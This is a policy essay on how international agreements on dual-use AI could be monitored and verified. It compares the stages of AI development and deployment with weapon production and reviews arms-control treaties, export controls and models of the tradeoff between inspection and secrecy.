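# Monitoring dual-use AI in development and in deployment, and how international agreements could be verified

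## The stages of building a weapon and an AI system

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states build, hold or use, and verification is how each state checks whether the others comply. Both developed around physical things such as missiles, warheads and chemical stocks, which someone has to manufacture, store and move. States have mostly checked one another at these late stages, and seldom while scientists were still developing a weapon. This approach suits artificial intelligence (AI) poorly, because training, the expensive step in making an AI model and the one outsiders are most likely to notice, comes early. Once a model is trained, copying it costs almost nothing.

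AI is also a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications. *The challenges of regulating dual-use technologies in arms control*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, lists farm drones, care robots and chatbots alongside autonomous weapons and image recognition for military decisions. It concludes that banning such a technology as a whole is generally neither possible nor desirable, so arms control has to limit its uses. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion. They compare AI with electricity and liken an agreement on "no AI" to nineteenth-century states agreeing not to industrialise. An agreement therefore has to cover something narrower, such as a particular use, a kind of system or a stage of the work.

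### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements on the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons. The list follows the order in which a weapon is built and used. For a missile, research covers propellants, materials and guidance, and much of it would serve a civilian rocket equally well. In development, engineers choose a design, build prototypes, fire them over a test range and revise the design when one fails. Production begins once the design works. A factory makes the missile in quantity, and each one needs its own motor, casing and fuel. Fielding means that military units receive the missiles, train crews and build storage for them. Employment is firing them in war.

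A weapon moves through these stages mostly in one direction. Armies do modify weapons after fielding them, but a change usually requires new parts and a workshop. Quantity also matters, since a state with one working prototype is in a very different position from a state with five hundred missiles, and it needs a factory to get from one to the other.

### From data to a working model

A present-day AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection between two of the simple processing units in the model's network. Training is the computation that sets the weights from data. The model produces an output, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs, for example when someone asks it to plan a trip. Both require compute,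 the computing power of specialised chips. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run by counting individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a general-purpose model, one that can perform many tasks. They first collect, clean and filter data, largely from the internet. They then pre-train the model, running tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet trained to respond appropriately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pre-training as often the most compute-intensive stage. However, recent gains have come increasingly from the stages after pre-training.

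This further work on the base model is called post-training. Developers may train the model on examples from one field, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate this training with testing until they are satisfied with the results, whereas a missile's flight trials come at the end of development.

The developer can now deploy the model. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own organisation, before public release or without any. In an external release, the company can offer access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own machines, or it can make an open-weight release, which lets anyone download them. The model also has to be built into a larger system. For example, GPT-5 is one part of ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access, filters and links to other software. The *International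 AI Safety Report 2026* puts this integration before deployment, which is right for a company's own products, but outside customers often integrate the model again after release for their own purposes. Updates and retraining continue for as long as anyone keeps the model in service.

### A scheme made for single-purpose systems

In 2022 Thomas Reinhold, a German arms-control researcher, proposed a scheme for military AI with seven steps and four components. The components are training data, classifiers, model and effector. For a drone that recognises tanks, the training data are labelled pictures of tanks and other things. Classifiers are the algorithms that sort inputs into categories. The model is what training produces, and the effector is whatever acts on the world, here the drone's weapon. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives a shorter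 sequence than Reinhold's seven steps. A developer defines the model's goals, acquires and prepares data, chooses a learning approach and its classifiers, and trains the weights. The model is then integrated into software or equipment.

This works for the drone because its developers start with a purpose that is visible in every later stage. Brockmann argues that the more a team structures and labels a data set, the more clearly the data set reflects what the team wants the model to do. Many arms producers curate their own training data, which makes it easier for an export authority to recognise a military product.

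Nearly every part of this description has to change for a general-purpose model. Its developer has no single task in mind, and another organisation may introduce the military goal later. An inspector can't infer an intention to build a weapon from training data that consists of text from across the internet. There is also no separate classifier, because the same weights are used for classification and for the model's other tasks. The system may have no effector either. A planning tool, for example, produces a summary or a ranked list, an officer reads it, and people with weapons act on the officer's orders. Reinhold's components are still useful as a list of things to look for, but an inspector would have to expect some of them to be absent and others to be at a different company.

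### One model's path into a planning tool

Press reports suggest that Claude, the general-purpose model of the US company Anthropic, was first trained for general use and then adapted for military use. The military version derives from the one open to the public, according to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari*, an Italian summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

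The Pentagon began to build Claude into the Maven Smart System, a military data platform by the US company Palantir, in late 2024. US forces had already used earlier versions of Maven during the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. Mail.ru's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, lists Claude's tasks in the system as identifying possible targets, tracking logistics and summarising intelligence from the field. Euronews' *Inside the US’s AI plans for defence and future warfare* (2026) cites American media reports that Claude helped in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and in preparations for an operation against Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. These reports do not establish how much Claude contributed to either.

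Anthropic and the military then fell out over the company's refusal to let Claude be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. In March 2026, the Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record", a status that eases its adoption across the armed forces (Semafor, 2026, *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system*). By September, the military's AI chief estimated that Maven had replaced six to ten older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). That same month, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to finish removing Anthropic's models from classified work and had begun to deploy leading models tuned for military purposes.

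The tuning puts part of development inside the armed forces. Punto Informatico describes a plan to train models from OpenAI and xAI on classified material, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, in a secure data centre. A trial with unclassified data, such as satellite images, would come first, and the companies' employees would see the secret data only in exceptional cases. Reinhold's scheme becomes somewhat more useful again here because a data set of battlefield assessments has an obvious purpose, but hardly anyone outside the data centre would be able to inspect it.

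### Where the two sequences part

Set side by side, the stages match well at the beginning and poorly from production onwards.

| Conventional weapon | AI model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Work on algorithms and training methods | Good; researchers share many basic algorithms openly |
| Development | Data preparation, pre-training, post-training | Good, though the heaviest single computation usually falls here |
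| Testing | Tests between rounds of post-training and after updates | Partial |
| Production | Copying the weights | Almost none |
| No counterpart | Internal deployment | None |
| Fielding | Release, or integration into a larger system | Partial; different organisations may do each |
| Employment | Inference, with retraining in between | Partial |

Production causes the most trouble. Building a second missile takes a factory, but making a second copy of a model takes only disk space. Running the copies takes chips, so hardware limits how many can work at once, but not how many exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has released them openly. Developers can also reproduce much of what a model can do without having the file. They do this through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs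 of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push the frontier forward, but it can spread abilities from models whose owners keep the weights private. Inspectors would therefore have very little to count under a treaty that capped each side's models the way arms treaties cap weapons.

Development also continues after a model is deployed. Developers keep fine-tuning the model without repeating pre-training, so its abilities can accumulate from one round to the next. They can also get better results without changing the weights, by letting the model compute for longer before it answers or by adding software that lets it plan and use tools. A test result therefore describes a model on a given date and in a given set-up. The same difficulty is more obvious in Maven, where the planning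 tool stays in place while the model inside it changes. An inspector who had examined the tool with Claude would know rather little about it with Claude's successor.

Internal deployment has no good equivalent among missiles. A prototype missile does no useful work for the laboratory that built it, but an unreleased AI model can write software or analyse documents for its developer as soon as it is good enough. From outside, a model used this way still looks as if it is in development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out such systems as ones that outsiders know especially little about. A rule that applied only from public release would not cover them, and one that applied from the end of training would require someone to determine when training ended, which is no longer easy.

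### Forbidding something and checking it

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations research institute UNIDIR and the London verification centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. Monitoring is the narrower task of collecting that information, using instruments or human inspectors.

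The process has five parts, which a simple example from the handbook illustrates. Suppose a treaty sets a rule that states must cut their troops by 10 per cent a year from a baseline of 35,000. Each state makes a declaration of its troop numbers, which would be 35,000 at the start and 31,500 a year later if it complies. Because a declaration could be false, the other parties monitor troop numbers. They may send inspectors to count soldiers at a base, or rely on national technical means, which are the monitoring state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools that work without the other side's help.

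If the inspectors then find 32,400 soldiers, somebody has to judge what the surplus means. It might come from a miscount, a late demobilisation, a dispute over who counts as a soldier, or cheating. UNIDIR and VERTIC expect a good procedure to distinguish minor breaches from serious ones and accidental breaches from deliberate ones. The last stage is the response, which usually starts with quiet talks and can end with sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may also achieve nothing. In 1993 the United States showed the Council satellite images to support its charge that North Korea was violating its nuclear obligations, but the Council did not act on the charge.

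Instruments alone are not enough to make the judgement. During the talks on a nuclear test ban, seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspections to settle the doubt would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, each government's position on inspections reflected a political view of how much uncertainty it could accept. The negotiators limited the 1963 treaty to what they could agree to check, so it left out underground tests.

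Other rules have taken effect with no checking procedure at all. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but made no provision for disputes or enforcement, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created its own organisation to promote compliance. Unchecked rules can still have value. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states keep to their agreements mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, and they count some bans without formal inspections among the successes. But a state can retaliate only if it notices the breach. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states have turned to formal verification particularly for weapons that a country can develop in secret, and a set of model weights on a server can surely be developed in secret too.

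An agreement can forbid one stage of building a weapon and have inspectors check another. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors focus on civilian nuclear plants and materials because they can measure a state's capabilities but not its intentions. An AI agreement might likewise forbid a military use and check the computing behind it. According to the War on the Rocks essay, computing is the most straightforward thing to monitor, since data centres and their power sources are visible from outside. But a data centre used to train a general-purpose model would look the same whether or not a defence ministry later adopted the model.

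## Which stages arms control treaties and export controls check

The texts of several treaties show that arms control applies at other stages as well as production. People often summarise it as applying at production alone, when a factory starts to make weapons in countable numbers.

### What five treaties forbid and what inspectors see

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 fits the summary fairly closely. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The article does not mention research or development, so it leaves open how much of either counts as manufacture. In 1968 William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate that, in the American view, manufacture included building a prototype explosive or making parts with no other use, but not enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under inspection. Lamberth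 and Scharre place the treaty at an earlier stage, technology development, because non-proliferation treaties aim to keep states from getting the technology behind a weapon.

International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors check civilian nuclear plants and materials. Each state declares how much material it has and where, and inspectors then measure the material on site, compare the plant's layout with the declared one and keep the site under surveillance (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). This works well for fuel that someone might divert into a bomb, but material accounting would not reveal a team designing a warhead on paper or on a computer, because that work needs no nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also leaves the five recognised nuclear powers free to keep developing new warheads.

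The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a much wider ban, which forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the job of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as looking for evidence that a state has produced banned chemicals and overseeing the destruction of stocks and production plants. Their inspections mostly do not cover laboratories. Under the convention's verification annex, a laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous listed chemicals, including nerve agents, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring it. States must declare any site used since 1946 mainly to develop chemical weapons, including laboratories and test sites, but routine inspections concentrate on stocks and production.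 One member can demand a challenge inspection of almost any site in another, though no member has yet done so.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also forbids development. Parties promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. The convention does not ban research, so a laboratory can study a dangerous pathogen to make a vaccine.

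The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues describe it as relying on national commitments and voluntary exchanges of information, with no formal verification process. These exchanges cover earlier stages than most inspections do, since states are supposed to report each year on high-security laboratories and biological defence research. But nobody verifies the reports, and many states do not submit them. While party to the convention, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme, which defectors later exposed. Negotiators later worked on an inspection system, but the United States rejected it, partly out of concern for companies' proprietary information.

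New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped deployed forces at 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers on each side. It did not restrict research or development, and its Article V expressly allowed both countries to modernise and replace their weapons. Inspectors visited bases and compared what they found with the other side's declarations. The first START treaty had also kept inspectors permanently at the gates of missile factories, but New START dropped this, which moved checking away from production. According to Wasil and colleagues, this may reflect the cost of a permanent presence and greater trust between the two countries. One provision did relate to development, allowing the two sides to exchange flight data from up to five missile tests a year. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty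 expired in February 2026.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers applies at an even later stage. It prohibits armies from using lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and states from transferring them to anyone. A state could develop and build such a laser without breaking the protocol, which has no inspection system.

The table compares these five treaties with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which went further than any other US–Soviet agreement in trying to define where development starts.

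| Agreement | Earliest stage the text forbids | What the other parties or inspectors check |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Manufacture, by states without nuclear weapons | Declared nuclear material and facilities |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Development | Nothing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Development | Mainly stocks, their destruction and production plants |
| New START (expired 2026) | Deployment above the limits | Missiles, bombers and warheads at bases |
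| Blinding-laser protocol | Transfer and use | Nothing |
| ABM Treaty (ended 2002) | Development, for mobile and space-based systems | Field tests and construction, mostly by satellite |

Only the chemical convention fits the usual summary well, and even there the ban begins earlier than the inspections.

### The industrial-age agreements

Rules on use, like the laser protocol, are the older kind. Lamberth and Scharre review the agreements that European powers signed between 1868 and 1936 on bullets, poison gas, air-delivered weapons, submarines and warships. The agreements limited the weapons a military could build or, for aircraft and submarines, how it could use them in war. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, for example, states agreed not to use exploding bullets lighter than 400 grams against one another. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 capped the size of battleships and the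 total tonnage of each fleet. Lamberth and Scharre find that none of the agreements tried to stop the spread of the underlying science and technology, such as chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

Several of these rules failed because their drafters guessed wrongly about the technology. The pre-war ban on gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Lamberth and Scharre consider Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 to have been technically within the rules. The Hague Convention of 1907 protected "undefended" cities from bombing, but its drafters did not foresee how little air defences could do to stop a raid. Maritime law required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first but found that even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a surfaced submarine.

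Limiting the science instead probably wouldn't have worked, because industry needed the same chemistry for dyes and fertiliser. The problem was that the rules described weapons by details that soon changed. The laser protocol avoids this by defining weapons by their intended purpose rather than by technical features such as beam power, so a new design can't easily get around it. However, an outsider can measure a laser's power much more easily than establish what its designers meant it for.

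### Where "development" began in the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Both superpowers expected that if one built such defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them. The treaty allowed each country to defend two areas, its capital and one missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each (Department of State, 1972). The two governments cut this to a single area in 1974.

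In Article V, each side promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Engineers could still develop and test fixed land-based defences at agreed ranges. The negotiators were stricter about mobile systems because a country that had already developed one could spread it across its territory quickly, giving the other side little warning.

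However, the treaty did not define "develop", and it provided for verification only by each side's own satellites and other national technical means, which could photograph a test range but not the inside of a laboratory. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the US understood the ban to start when "field testing is initiated on either a prototype or breadboard model" (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, 1985). A breadboard model is a rough working assembly built to see whether a design functions. On this reading, a team could design a space laser, build its parts and run them in the laboratory, and the ban would apply only when the team tested an assembled device outside. Most of what an engineer would call development was therefore legal. Soviet negotiators implicitly accepted this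 reading, but the two sides never wrote it down as an agreed definition.

The missing definition became important in 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to build a national missile defence that might include lasers in orbit. Both governments then tried to change where the limit fell, in opposite directions.

The American attempt relied on Article II, which defined an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The Heritage Foundation argued that Article V therefore covered only the technology of 1972, and that the United States could develop and test lasers anywhere as long as it did not deploy them. It could also cite Smith himself, who had told a senator that the treaty did not prohibit development work on lasers. Defenders of the traditional reading could reply that the treaty allowed this work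 for lasers at fixed sites on land but prohibited it for lasers in space.

According to Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, a group of senior officials adopted the broader reading on 4 October 1985, and the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced it on television two days later. Smith protested that it would make the treaty a dead letter. After a heated meeting on 11 October, the administration settled on a compromise, declaring the broader reading correct but promising not to act on it for the time being.

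John Rhinelander, a former legal adviser to the US negotiators, thought that the new reading made no sense as a bargain. The Soviet Union was strong in existing missile defences and the United States in new technology. He saw no reason for the Soviet Union to accept a permanent ban on developing mobile versions of existing defences while leaving the United States free to develop and test those based on new technology. Irish found the wording of Article II ambiguous, but thought that the treaty's text on balance supported the stricter reading. Rhinelander's argument seems stronger because it does not depend on two words in a definition.

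At talks in Geneva in March 1985, the Soviet government proposed a ban that would begin at an earlier stage, forbidding the development of space weapons "including scientific research". The CIA's 1986 paper *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* reports that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had admitted even before the talks opened that a ban on scientists preparing papers in a laboratory would be hard to verify. It also reports that Mikhail Gorbachev then explained that he did not mean basic science, but work under military contracts that had reached models, prototypes and outdoor tests. He said that satellites able to read car licence plates could surely observe such tests. Faced with the question of verification, the Soviet side had retreated to roughly the point that Smith named in 1972.

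The United States also suggested that each government visit the other's laboratories to see what it was researching. Gorbachev agreed to open Soviet laboratories, but only to verify a ban. By mid-1986 his negotiators were proposing to ban building mock-ups and test models of space-based defences, inside laboratories as well as outside, and to let inspectors into the laboratories to check.

The CIA also noticed that under this plan, a ban starting with the first mock-up would have stopped American projects at an earlier point than Soviet ones. Soviet designers built a mock-up after the authorities had approved a weapon for full development, while American engineers often built and tested mock-ups before anyone had chosen a design. Negotiators who want to set a limit at a particular stage of development therefore need to know how each side organises its work, as well as agree on a name for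 the stage. The same problem could easily arise between AI developers who divide training and testing differently.

Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the strict reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, although the Pentagon planned some that came very close to that limit. In a 1988 memorandum, the Pentagon approved a future test of a space laser against rockets, partly on the ground that the targets would be accelerating downwards instead of upwards. The clearest Soviet violation was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that the United States gave formal notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. For most of three decades it prevented nationwide missile defences, but its ban on development was in practice a ban on field tests.

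### Rules that reach further back

A ban on testing can slow development without access to laboratories. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, and its preamble gives the aim of constraining "the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is largely in place. Baker describes a system of about 300 stations that detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles from an explosion, which analysts use to locate it.

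How much a test ban hinders a weapons designer depends on the design. The United States dropped a simple type of uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested one, and South Africa later built several bombs without a full nuclear test. A country that wants a compact warhead for a missile has more reason to test. States with long test records can instead use computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, both of which the treaty allows. A test ban therefore holds back newcomers with ambitious designs more than it does the established nuclear powers.

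Missile tests have also exposed development. Baker finds that the strongest US–Russian monitoring systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations, including the development of a banned type of missile. The best-known case concerns Russia's 9M729 cruise missile and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty could permit either kind of test alone, but the two together indicated a banned weapon. Russia denied the charge. Even if Coats was right, the evidence still came from flights in the open, late in development.

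Export controls apply to development by restricting the knowledge that goes into it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, defines "technology" as the specific information necessary for the "development", "production" or "use" of a product. It defines "development" as all phases before serial production, from design research and design concepts to the assembly and testing of prototypes. A company may therefore need a licence to send design data to a foreign customer, as it would to send the machine itself. AI models do not go through serial production in the ordinary sense, so under this definition nearly all work on them would count as development.

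The controls exempt technology already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which Wassenaar defines as work done principally to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical aim. A physicist who studies how a crystal behaves at high temperature would normally be exempt, while an engineer who uses the results to design a turbine blade for a fighter jet might not be. For work that falls between these cases, somebody has to judge its purpose.

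Licensing officers see only part of development because they examine transfers to foreigners. A state that designs a weapon at home with its own people does not need an export license. Wassenaar has no inspectors, and its members apply the control lists through their own laws. Members decide by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates. Because AI changes quickly, an outdated list may be as much of a weakness as the lack of inspections.

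Weapons reviews start earlier than any of the inspections. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, applies to "the study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon. At each of these stages, a state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. For example, military lawyers reviewing an automatic targeting system could ask during design whether it can distinguish soldiers from civilians, and have the engineers change it if it can't. But the state reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the result, so a rival government learns almost nothing from the review. Only a minority of states are known to carry out such reviews regularly, and one of them, the United States, has never ratified the protocol.

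Three German researchers, Jürgen Altmann, Götz Neuneck and Christian Mölling, have proposed a more ambitious approach called preventive arms control, in which states assess a military technology while it is still in research or development and limit it before armed forces come to depend on it. Assessors first work out what the technology could do and how armies would probably use it. They then ask whether it would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, make relations between states less stable, or endanger people, society or the environment. If it would, they draft a limit and a way to verify it. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), Altmann applied the method to weapons that mostly did not exist yet. The limits he proposes generally start at development or testing and leave basic research unrestricted.

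This idea has some historical support. Lamberth and Scharre list several weapons or activities that states restricted in advance, including blinding lasers, biological weapons, nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, and military bases in Antarctica. They suggest that a ban may be easier before armed forces rely on a weapon for defence. But they also warn that states unsure of a new technology's value tend to keep the option open, and the gas rules show how badly early drafters can misjudge it. The list of successes also calls for some caution, because few governments had much use for a base in Antarctica, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and many governments consider military AI very valuable.

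### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Inspectors have checked development directly a few times. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the facilities for researching and developing them. UN inspectors searched laboratories, took away documents and questioned scientists. A state that has not just lost a war is unlikely to agree to these terms.

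Under pressure from sanctions, Iran accepted a much narrower rule in the 2015 nuclear deal, which forbade it to design or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices, whether or not nuclear material was involved. The deal is an unusually clear case of an arms control agreement forbidding a kind of computation. Russia argued, however, that the IAEA had no authority to verify that section, and in 2017 the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, acknowledged that its tools for doing so were limited. The United States left the deal the following year.

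Treaties often forbid development, but inspectors seldom check for it. Outsiders who discovered forbidden development usually did so because someone tested a weapon in the open or an insider talked.

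## Why production is easier to inspect than research

An inspector who searches a military base for banned missiles also sees the fences, the guards and whatever else the army keeps there. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this side effect is the main reason states rarely agree to limit their arms. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without exposing secrets that an opponent could use in a war or an arms race. They expect states not to reach an agreement when no level of inspection can meet both conditions.

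### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Coe and Vaynman set out the argument as a game between two states. State B can secretly invest in a weapon. State A can attack, build weapons of its own, or offer B concessions in return for restraint. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, B has no reason to cheat secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that B's programme produces the weapon in a given period, τ is the chance that A notices a programme that has not yet succeeded, and k is the programme's cost. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than after being caught and punished. S is the total that the two states save by avoiding war or an arms race, and the most that A can offer B as a reward. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

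States have to watch a rival more closely if it could arm quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, A needs about a one-in-three chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, A needs a chance of nearly nine in ten.

Satellites and spies may give A a high enough τ by themselves. If they don't, B can raise it by admitting inspectors. If inspections revealed only cheating, B would have no reason to refuse them, and Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could then always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon. But inspections also improve A's prospects in a war. With enough access, A would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement, so B refuses to allow that much. Coe and Vaynman also assume that A never mistakes innocent activity for cheating.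 Frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain, and they seem most likely with dual-use technology.

Iraq is the starkest of these cases. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The Iraqi office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not examine it without learning about his security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons.

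One of their comparisons helps explain why inspectors prefer to monitor production. It contrasts a ban on making fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban that lets states make the material but not turn it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. Turning the material into a weapon is a small job that a state could do quickly at any of many military bases and disguise as conventional explosives testing. Inspectors would need much more access to check the second ban and would see many more unrelated secrets. Similarly, the 2015 Iran deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not easy access to the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

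An activity is easier to inspect if it is bulky, slow and stays in one place, and these traits matter more than how late it comes in the process. Weaponisation, for example, comes after the production of fissile material but is harder to check.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how production can be inspected without revealing too much. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which the Soviet Union rejected. American officials then realised that they could not accept such inspections at home either. In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman describe how the two sides solved this by stationing inspectors at the exit of one production plant in each country. The Soviet plant made both a banned missile and a permitted one, with identical first stages. A sensor measured the second stage through the closed canister, so the Americans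 could tell the missiles apart without learning how either worked. Research is harder to inspect this way because people can carry ideas out of a laboratory without taking anything an inspector could measure.

In 1963 the trade-off became a dispute over how many inspections to allow. According to War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. According to an American paper from that year, which Coe and Vaynman cite, the Soviet Union mainly feared giving away information about military targets. But four extra visits a year seem unlikely to have shifted the military balance much, so the trade-off explains why the two sides bargained over inspections better than it explains why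 they did not compromise on a number.

### Two properties of a technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that how severe this trade-off is for a technology depends on two properties, distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. They judge it by four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks, while a dangerous microbe is invisible to the eye and may have peaceful uses.
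- **Development path.** Deception is easier if the military and civilian versions need the same equipment and manufacturing steps.
- **Doctrine and deployment.** Armed forces may keep or use the technology in a recognisable way, such as putting missiles in underground silos.
- **Speed of conversion.** If a civilian product takes months to turn into a weapon, other states have time to notice.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Its two attributes are pervasiveness, which is the range and depth of those uses, and marginal cost, which is the cost of each additional unit and matters because cheap technologies spread. Inspecting a widely used technology is risky because many other weapons may share its weaknesses. An inspector who examines one military drone could learn how to defeat several others. The technology also tends to sit beside unrelated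 equipment, and inspectors in civilian factories may learn trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe rate a technology's integration into the military separately from its integration into the civilian economy. For instance, a few specialised military units handle chemical weapons, while the chemical industry supplies almost everyone. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to worry most about their armed forces and then about their industries.

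States need more monitoring when distinguishability is low, and high integration makes the same monitoring more dangerous to accept. Each property can be high or low, so there are four combinations.

| Combination | Prediction | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Best prospects, since the technology creates few obstacles | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970; spacecraft before 1970 |
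| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Modest prospects; states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | 6 | Nuclear technology; chemical weapons |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Modest prospects; states rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see | 16 | Warships; aircraft; artillery |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Worst prospects, a "dead zone" for agreements | 5 | Cyber weapons; recent drones; spacecraft after 1970 |

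The cases come from 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of these (rockets, spacecraft, biotechnology, drones and firearms) appear twice because their properties changed over time, giving 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe graded each episode and studied whether states had tried to limit the technology, what they agreed to and how they planned to check compliance. They also compared their list with every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 so that the list would include every capability an agreement had limited.

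The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 illustrate the largest group. They had no inspections because battleships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Talks on armies and air forces failed in the same period. Commercial aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, so any limit would have needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

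### Missiles, satellites and reactors

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missile forces. American intelligence already knew where the main Soviet space facilities were, but the space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military one. The United States therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space launchers had become larger and still flew from well-known sites with a lot of support equipment, while many military missiles now stood in hardened silos. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed on missile limits in the SALT I accords of 1972. Vaynman and Volpe attribute much of the change to the rockets having become easier to distinguish.

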